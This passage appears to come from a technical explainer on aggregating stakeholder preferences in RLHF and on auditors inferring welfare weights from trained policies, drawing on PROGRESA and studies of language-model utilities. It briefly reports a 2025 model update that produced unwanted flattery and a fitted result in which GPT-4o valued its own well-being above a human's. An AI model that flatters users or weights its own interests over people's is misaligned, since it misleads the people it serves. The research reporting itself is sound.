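Uₙ = Σ q(z) · (p(z) − ½) · (θₙ · α(z)) = θₙ · ψ,

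where ψ = Σ q(z) · (p(z) − ½) · α(z) is the model's impact vector. The vector is the same for everyone and has one number per feature. Anyone's welfare is its dot product with their weights, just as a return is the dot product of occupancy and reward.

Mara and Jon fit this description. Sound plans make up 60% of the questions and flawed plans 40%. The two features are praise and correctness. Choosing praise over criticism changes them by (1, 1) for a sound plan and by (1, −1) for a flawed one. Mara's weights are (1, 0) and Jon's are (0, 1). If the chatbot praises every sound plan and a fraction p of the flawed ones, its impact is (0.1 + 0.4p, 0.5 − 0.4p). Each component is that person's return from earlier minus the 0.5 they would get from coin tosses.

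The achievable impact vectors form a convex polytope, which for Mara and Jon is a parallelogram. A model with 15 weights cannot set p(z) separately for thousands of questions, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can match the impact of any choice of p(z) values. The match is exact if the impact lies inside the polytope and as close as desired if it lies on the boundary. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare therefore means maximising a linear function over a convex set. The best model answers each question as a person with the weighted average of everyone's preferences would.

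### Voting question by question

Suppose the developer uses each person's reported weights only to determine which answer they vote for on each question, that gaining a vote never makes an answer less likely, and that the model always gives an answer that everyone votes for. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question's term. Voting for the answer they like less can only make the one they prefer less likely. Honest weights produce the right vote on every question, and doubling the weights changes no votes.

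Random dictatorship belongs to this family. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes has the same effect on welfare as drawing a person at random and answering as they would. For Mara and Jon, this means praising all sound plans and half of the flawed ones. The developer can give people unequal chances of being drawn, as long as those chances do not depend on what anyone reports.

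Majority voting on each question also qualifies, so the family is larger than Gibbard's theorem permits for unrestricted preferences. The proof depends on people caring about each question separately. A stakeholder who wants the chatbot to help with either both parties' campaign letters or neither might gain by voting strategically on one letter, depending on how they expect the other vote to go.

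### Why the welfare loss has no upper limit

Majority voting doesn't account for how much people care about each question, which can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three questions. Each person gains 3 from a yes on one question, a different one for each person, and loses 1 from a yes on each of the other two. If they all vote in their own interest, each question fails by two votes to one. Yet three yes results would leave each person better off by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 than three no results.

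| Rule | Gain for each person |
|---|---|
| Yes to everything | 1 |
| Coin toss on each question | 0.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.33 |
| Majority vote on each question | 0 |

Both strategyproof rules do worse than coin tosses for all three people, because two of the three vote no on every question.

The loss can be far larger when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 if a chatbot gives a certain answer, and one person loses 1,000. Random dictatorship gives that answer 99% of the time, for an average net loss of about 892, while withholding it would cause no loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any selection probabilities, there are preferences under which random dictatorship achieves only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare, so its distortion is unbounded. This holds for any probabilities because the developer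 must fix them before learning who has the most at stake.

Other models limit the loss by restricting the stakes. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), random dictatorship has a distortion of less than 3 if people and options are points in a space and each person's disutility is their distance from the chosen option. If each person's utilities add up to the same total, its distortion grows in proportion to m^1.5 for m options, compared with √m for the best randomised rule. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that in some problems with normalised utilities, the best strategyproof rules do almost as well as the best rules that use only rankings. The welfare lost by requiring strategyproofness thus depends heavily on whether one person can care vastly more than another.

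### Welfare floors as extra weight

A developer who worries more about harm than about misreporting can set a welfare floor bₙ for each person and maximise the weighted sum of welfare subject to

θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

Each floor is a linear constraint that cuts off part of the polytope, so a linear programme can find the best remaining impact. Suppose Mara has a weight of 0.6, Jon has a weight of 0.4, and the developer requires Jon's welfare to be at least 0.2.

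| | Flawed plans praised | Mara | Jon | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 100% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Floor of 0.2 for Jon | 75% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Linear programming theory implies that the solution also maximises a weighted sum without floors, in which person n's weight rises from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their floor. Jon's extra weight of 0.2 is also the rate at which protecting him lowers the original weighted average, so raising his welfare by 0.1 lowers that average by 0.02. The new weights are 0.6 each, which makes praising any share of the flawed plans equally good, so the developer still needs the floor to arrive at 75%.

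A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than with coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider floors equal to what each person would get from random dictatorship, and floors that limit each person's loss to a fraction of their own best achievable welfare. Another option is to set the highest floor that everyone can have at once, which is a maximin rule. For Mara and Jon this floor is 0.3, because their welfare cannot add up to more than 0.6.

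Floors can create a new reason to misreport. If Jon claims to care half as much about accuracy as he does, the developer must double his real welfare to raise his reported welfare to the floor of 0.2. The chatbot then praises only 25% of flawed plans and Jon gets 0.4. Setting the floor as a fraction of each person's maximum removes this incentive, because halving the reported weights also halves the floor. It does not make the rule strategyproof in general.

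### Four data sets

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences for each participant in four data sets. These covered kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, replies from language models and the trolley problems of the Moral Machine website. Visitors to that website choose which of two groups a vehicle should spare. The analysis assumed that a deployed system would face the same questions as those recorded in the data. The table gives the welfare lost under random dictatorship compared with the utilitarian optimum. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares voting for each answer, so 66 points means a split of 83% to 17%.

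| Data set | Features | Choices predicted correctly | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language-model replies | 15 | 74.5% | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 60.1% | 41 points | 41.8% |

The losses are well below the worst case and shrink as majorities grow. However, the strength of a fitted preference partly reflects how consistently a person answered, which is an imperfect measure of how much they care. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because the fitted preferences there predict choices only slightly better than chance.

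The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data set. The utilitarian optimum, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than coin tosses would have. Welfare floors removed this harm by design, but higher floors reduced mean welfare more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

It is less certain who those people are, because the researchers had only about 57 comparisons per annotator. When they split each annotator's comparisons randomly in half and estimated everyone's effects on everyone else from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. An annotator who clicks carelessly can look like someone with unusual preferences, and a floor would then give extra weight to their mistakes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences.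 In two RLHF data sets they analysed, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating some questions would help a developer check whether someone near a floor holds a stable preference.

The assumption of linear utility mattered less in these tests. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If people's true utilities had this curved form, deploying the linear model would have lost between 0.9% and 4.0% of the achievable welfare.

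### Sampling a labeller or choosing the Borda winner

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF has the same impact as answering each question by picking a labeller at random and following their choice. The earlier result was that RLHF favours the response with the highest Borda score. Both results follow from the same first-order condition on the fitted scores. They appear to conflict because the developer uses those scores differently in each case.

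Suppose again that the possible replies are frank, diplomatic and evasive, that each question offers a choice between two of them, and that every pair is equally common. The model can use its fitted scores directly as choice probabilities, or optimise further and always give the higher-scoring reply.

| Chance of choosing | Random labeller | Scores used as probabilities | Higher score always wins |
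|---|---|---|---|
| Frank over diplomatic | 55% | 37% | 0% |
| Frank over evasive | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| Diplomatic over evasive | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Frank, average of its two pairs | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Diplomatic, average of its two pairs | 72.5% | 72.5% | 100% |

As before, the fitted scores reproduce only each reply's average, but that is all the impact vector depends on. Further optimisation, such as reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, gives the diplomatic reply whenever it is available, because that reply is the Borda winner.

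The incentives also differ. When the scores serve as probabilities, an annotator who mildly prefers one reply, and would naturally pick it 70% of the time, gains by picking it every time. Once everyone always picks their preferred reply, the result is question-by-question voting, and nobody can gain by exaggerating further.

If the developer optimises the scores, annotators can also gain by reporting the reverse of a preference, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Suppose the 55% who rank the frank reply first start choosing the evasive reply over the diplomatic one, contrary to their real views. The diplomatic reply's average falls from 72.5% to 45%, and the frank reply wins with 55%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as mechanism design, in which the developer chooses incentives and sampling methods as well as an aggregation rule.

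### A median-based estimator and its costs

The question-by-question rules assume that the developer knows each person's reported preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider how to estimate these preferences from noisy comparisons. They first use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare for k labellers. With ten labellers, for example, a dictatorial method may choose an option worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others, even though another option is worth almost 1 to all ten.

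Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates a separate vector of feature weights from each labeller's comparisons, with a margin of error for the estimates. It takes the median weight for each feature and selects the policy with the best return under the least favourable medians those margins allow. Suppose five labellers' weights on warmth are −2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 1.6 and the median is 2. If the first labeller reports −20 instead, the mean falls to −2 but the median stays at 2.

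The guarantee requires that a policy can set each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum according to the sign of its median weight, and a labeller can never change that sign in their favour by lying. If more warmth always meant less accuracy, a labeller might gain by misreporting their weight on one to influence the other.

Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change a sign. The most a labeller can gain by reporting falsely shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. Each labeller's comparisons must also cover every policy that a false report could lead to, whereas ordinary guarantees require coverage only of the best policy.

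The bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first is proportional to k/√n, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep it constant. The second comes from using a median instead of a mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that this part shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but their proof assumes that the median approaches the mean, which does not hold if preferences are skewed. In the example with three people and three questions, the weights on each question are 3, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0.33 and a median of −1. The median method would answer no to every question, and adding more people with the same mix of preferences would not change this.

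### Features, questions and the choice of weights

All these guarantees hold only for a fixed list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only an approximation if training changes the model's internal features or if the list omits something people care about. A person who cares about an omitted feature may also gain by exaggerating their interest in a listed feature that tends to accompany it.

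The developer must also know which questions the system will receive. Jon's floor of 0.2 was based on 40% of plans being flawed. If the share rises to 60% and the chatbot still praises 75% of flawed plans, his welfare falls to 0.05. A developer would have to recalculate the floors as usage changes, or set them high enough to leave a margin.

Somebody also has to choose the weights and floors, which gives them considerable power. Ordinary RLHF already involves such a choice, because recruiting annotators determines whose preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that their framework makes the consequences of these choices visible and open to challenge, but they leave it to governance to decide who should make them.

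The baseline for harm is part of that choice. Coin tosses are a low standard for a chatbot that people already use, and a floor of zero would allow an update to make someone much worse off than they are now. A floor based on the current model would prevent this, but it would also protect whoever the current model happens to favour. Either floor protects only people whose preferences the developer has measured, which excludes anyone outside the annotator pool.

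## Inferring stakeholder weights from a trained policy

An auditor may receive a trained policy with no record of how its developer weighed the people it affects. If the auditor can measure the returns of that policy and its alternatives, they can look for the weights, if any, that would have made it the best choice.

### Weights that would justify C or B

Suppose the developer chose C from the three policies in the running example. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be non-negative weights on the stakeholders that sum to 1. C's weighted total is at least as high as the others' when

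- against A: w₂ + 5w₃ ≥ 7w₁
- against B: 4w₂ + 2w₃ ≥ w₁.

Any weights that put C ahead of A also put C ahead of B, so the comparison with B adds no information. The remaining weights fill 49% of the triangle of possible weights. Stakeholder 1's weight can be at most 5/12 (about 0.42), but either of the other two could have all the weight or none. The auditor can rule out equal weights, under which A beats C by 18 to 17.

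That conclusion depends on the scales of the returns, since doubling stakeholder 3's returns would make C the best policy under equal weights. We can infer only the product of each stakeholder's weight and scale from the choice of C, so we cannot conclude that the developer favoured stakeholder 3 unless we have a reason to treat a point for stakeholder 3 as equal to a point for stakeholder 1.

Now suppose the developer chose B. Its total is at least as high as A's when w₃ ≥ 2w₁ + w₂, and at least as high as C's when w₁ ≥ 4w₂ + 2w₃. Together these conditions require w₁ ≥ 4w₁ + 6w₂, so w₁ and w₂ must be zero, and then w₃ must be zero too. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that the developer maximised a weighted sum. No weights fit because the lottery between A and C gives every stakeholder more than B does, and this stays true when the returns are rescaled.

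Measured returns contain errors, so the auditor should also check how far B falls short of being optimal. The shortfall is smallest with weights of 5/12 on stakeholder 1 and 7/12 on stakeholder 3, which give B a weighted total of 4 and both A and C a total of 4.75. If measurement error could account for this gap of 0.75, B might have been optimal. A linear programme can find the weights that minimise the shortfall for any number of stakeholders and policies.

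### Learning a welfare function from decisions

B is the best policy under maximin, so a developer who cared mainly about the worst-off stakeholder could have chosen it deliberately. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to infer the form of a planner's welfare function as well as the weights. They assume that the planner maximises a weighted power mean of people's utilities, which must be positive:

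M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p).

The number p determines how much priority the worst-off receive. M is a weighted average when p = 1, approaches weighted Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest utility as p falls towards minus infinity. With equal weights, each of the three policies is best for some values of p.

| Value of p | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0.72 | A |
| Between −3.4 and 0.72 | C |
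| Below −3.4 | B |

A single decision again leaves a range of possible weights. Pardeshi and colleagues prove upper bounds on how many decisions are needed to predict the planner's later choices. If the planner compares pairs of options, the number of comparisons needed for d people grows in proportion to log d when the weights are known and d log d when they are unknown. Going from 10 people to 1,000 therefore triples the number when the weights are known and multiplies it by 300 when they are unknown. If the planner picks the wrong option with probability ρ, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for a 10% error rate and 25 for 40%.

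These results guarantee accurate predictions about similar decisions, which is easier than finding the true p and weights. Pardeshi and colleagues tested both in a simulation based on a US food-donation service, using utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 stakeholders. They invented a planner, generated noisy decisions and tried to recover the planner's welfare function. The estimated weights approached the true ones as data increased and noise fell. Estimates of p varied more when the planner only compared options than when they gave each option a welfare score. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest this is because changing a negative p has little effect on how well the model fits. An auditor might therefore predict a planner's choices well without learning how strongly the planner favours the worst-off.

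The simulation also assumed that the utilities were known exactly and that the planner followed a power mean. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a trained policy.

### Who benefits and who counts for more

An auditor has to estimate how much each person benefits, since a programme might put one group first because that group gains more or because its welfare counts for more. If a payment is worth 3 points to one household and 1 point to another, the programme could rank the first household higher while giving its welfare as little as a third of the other's weight.

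*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separated these explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997 and paid families an average of 197 pesos a month. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also introduced the programme in 320 randomly selected villages before 186 others, so the researchers could estimate its effects on consumption, child health and school attendance for different kinds of household.

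They then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, assuming that a household's priority depends on

welfare weight × (fixed value of being paid + value of the estimated effects) + random error.

The statistical model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. At each place in the ranking, every remaining household's chance of coming next rises with its priority.

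Separating weights from benefits requires characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much its welfare counts. Björkegren and colleagues assumed this was true of a household's detailed mix of ages and sexes, such as its number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such an assumption, welfare weights alone could explain the ranking equally well.

The table converts their estimates to percentages. Each row compares households that are otherwise similar.

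| Characteristic | Priority, ignoring benefits | Implied welfare weight | 95% interval for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +83% | −16% | −20% to −4% |
| One more member | +12% | +11% | +9% to +13% |
| 10% more income | −2.2% | −1.8% | −2.2% to −1.3% |
| Head finished middle school | −63% | −52% | −61% to −39% |

The programme favoured indigenous households, but they also gained much more from it than other households did, so equal welfare weights would have given them even higher priority. The programme gave poor and large families extra weight that their benefits could not explain.

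The intervals make the result for indigenous households look more certain than it is. The main analysis measured consumption on a logarithmic scale, so an extra peso counts for more in a household that has less. With consumption measured in pesos instead, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, but still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The choice of scale for measuring benefits can therefore change the sign of a weight, as it could for stakeholder 3. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), estimated benefits with a different statistical method and found a weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households.

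The estimates for health and schooling were much less precise, and the interval for sick days included both positive and negative values. Families influence these outcomes through their own choices, so the weight measures only how far the government's valuation differs from theirs. A weight near zero would therefore not mean that the government was indifferent to children's health.

Björkegren and colleagues also analysed a new poverty score that the government adopted in 2003. The score implied a weight about 6% higher for indigenous households, close to the 7% implied by the median answers in a 2023 survey of Mexican residents. An auditor could compare a chatbot before and after an update in the same way if a randomised trial had measured how each version affected different users.

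### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Auditors can ask a language model about trade-offs directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

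They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x leads by 1 on average and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this one allows choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others.

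The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. In free-text answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between groups of people, which are a form of welfare weight. They fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then found how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this measure, about ten American lives had the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life. GPT-4o's own well-being also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

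A logarithmic curve turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. If two countries' curves both have a = 1 and are 2.3 points apart, the exchange rate is 10, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Halving the gap reduces the rate to about 3.2. A ten-to-one exchange rate is therefore only as reliable as the fitted utilities behind it, which depend on how the researchers asked the questions.

### Sensitivity to order and wording

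Some models choose the same letter whichever outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and they found that this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

Averaging does not always recover a stable preference. Suppose a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, which matches the model's behaviour in neither case. Such effects are systematic, so repeating the question will not remove them. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues treat the inconsistencies that remain as random variation.

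Mazeika and colleagues checked for such effects. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels, or placed the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

Other researchers have found larger effects. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinions changed models' answers. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the apparent direction of the change. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas and repeated the test in English translation. Between two and six answers flipped, but one Claude model gave more extreme answers than another in both versions. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable than any one model's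 exchange rates.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values inferred from a language model's short answers and those inferred from its long ones. This is a problem for audits that use one-letter answers, since most people use chatbots for longer replies.

Concrete decisions may be more stable than descriptions of values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% (standard deviation relative to the mean) when the prompt was reworded, while decisions in described scenarios varied by 2.5%. This was a mild test, because the researchers asked language models to reword the prompts for clarity.

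### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

Even stable answers may have little influence on what a model does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and another offered one it had ranked low. Three language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

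The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the work could change and that the judges could detect the change.

| Version tested | Compared with | Share of contests won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
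| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for highly ranked outcomes is consistent with chance, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. A simple appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they were capable of doing better. They also did worse work for causes that developers had probably trained them to avoid, so the stated consequences sometimes affected quality.

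This is good evidence that the fitted utilities did not act as incentives in these tasks, but they may still be relevant to other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals. A more direct test of unequal treatment would be to give a model applications for aid that differ only in the applicant's nationality and see which ones it recommends.

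### Behaviour, intention and goals

Weights inferred from a policy can summarise its behaviour, indicate what its designers intended, or describe a goal the system itself pursues. Each interpretation requires different evidence.

As a summary of behaviour, the weights only have to predict what the policy does, including in cases the auditor did not use to fit them. The utilities in Zhou and Ackerman's study predict further forced choices but not the quality of written work.

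The weights that best describe a policy can differ from what its designers intended. Suppose the chatbot that serves Mara and Jon praises every sound plan and 75% of the flawed ones. Among weighted sums, only equal weights make this optimal, since unequal weights would favour praising either all the flawed plans or none. Yet the developer in the earlier example reached 75% using weights of 0.6 for Mara and 0.4 for Jon, plus a welfare floor for Jon. An auditor who saw only the chatbot's replies would infer equal weights and miss the floor.

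In PROGRESA, too, officials designed the score to predict which households were poor, without estimating how much each would benefit. Nobody had to decide that indigenous households' welfare should count for less. To learn what designers intended, an auditor needs records of the training objective and the reasons for it. The result may still not match the objective. OpenAI chose the reward signals for its April 2025 update but did not want the flattery that followed.

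To show that a system has a goal of its own, an auditor would need evidence that it pursues the same outcome by different means and in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results as signs of an emerging value system, citing the coherence of the models' choices and information about the utilities in their internal activity. But a model could also give coherent answers by reproducing a consistent pattern from its training data. Zhou and Ackerman's results favour this more limited interpretation for the models they tested, since the models did not do better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

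### Training failures and untested situations

All these methods assume that the policy is roughly the best one available for some set of weights. Suppose a developer weights the three stakeholders equally and aims for A, but ends up with C because training stops too early. C's total is only one point below the best possible, but the auditor will wrongly conclude that the developer gave at least one other stakeholder more weight than stakeholder 1.

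The random error in Björkegren and colleagues' model can account for mistakes that are unrelated to who people are, but not for mistakes concentrated in one group. If a chatbot gives worse answers in Swahili because its training data contained little Swahili, an auditor may infer a low weight on Swahili speakers even though the training objective treated all users equally. Comparing the chatbot only with others that the developer could have trained from the same data would avoid this error. But that comparison would ignore the developer's decision not to collect more Swahili text, which may itself reflect how much the developer cared about those users.

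Inferred weights can also fail to predict choices in new situations. Putting all the weight on stakeholder 2 explains the choice of C, and so does putting it all on stakeholder 3. If the next choice is between policies with returns of (5, 9, 2) and (5, 5, 7), the first weighting favours (5, 9, 2) and the second favours (5, 5, 7), so the earlier choice provides no basis for a prediction.

An auditor can look for situations like this and test the policy in them, much as an analyst chooses the next question for Noor. The auditor can run many more tests than the analyst can ask questions, because Noor would get tired. The auditor can also infer weights separately from different kinds of situation, as Björkegren and colleagues suggest doing for different government programmes. If a chatbot's comments on business plans imply equal weights for Mara and Jon, but its comments on essays imply twice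 as much weight for Mara, no single pair of weights explains both. The auditor then cannot reliably predict how the chatbot will treat Mara and Jon when they ask about something else.
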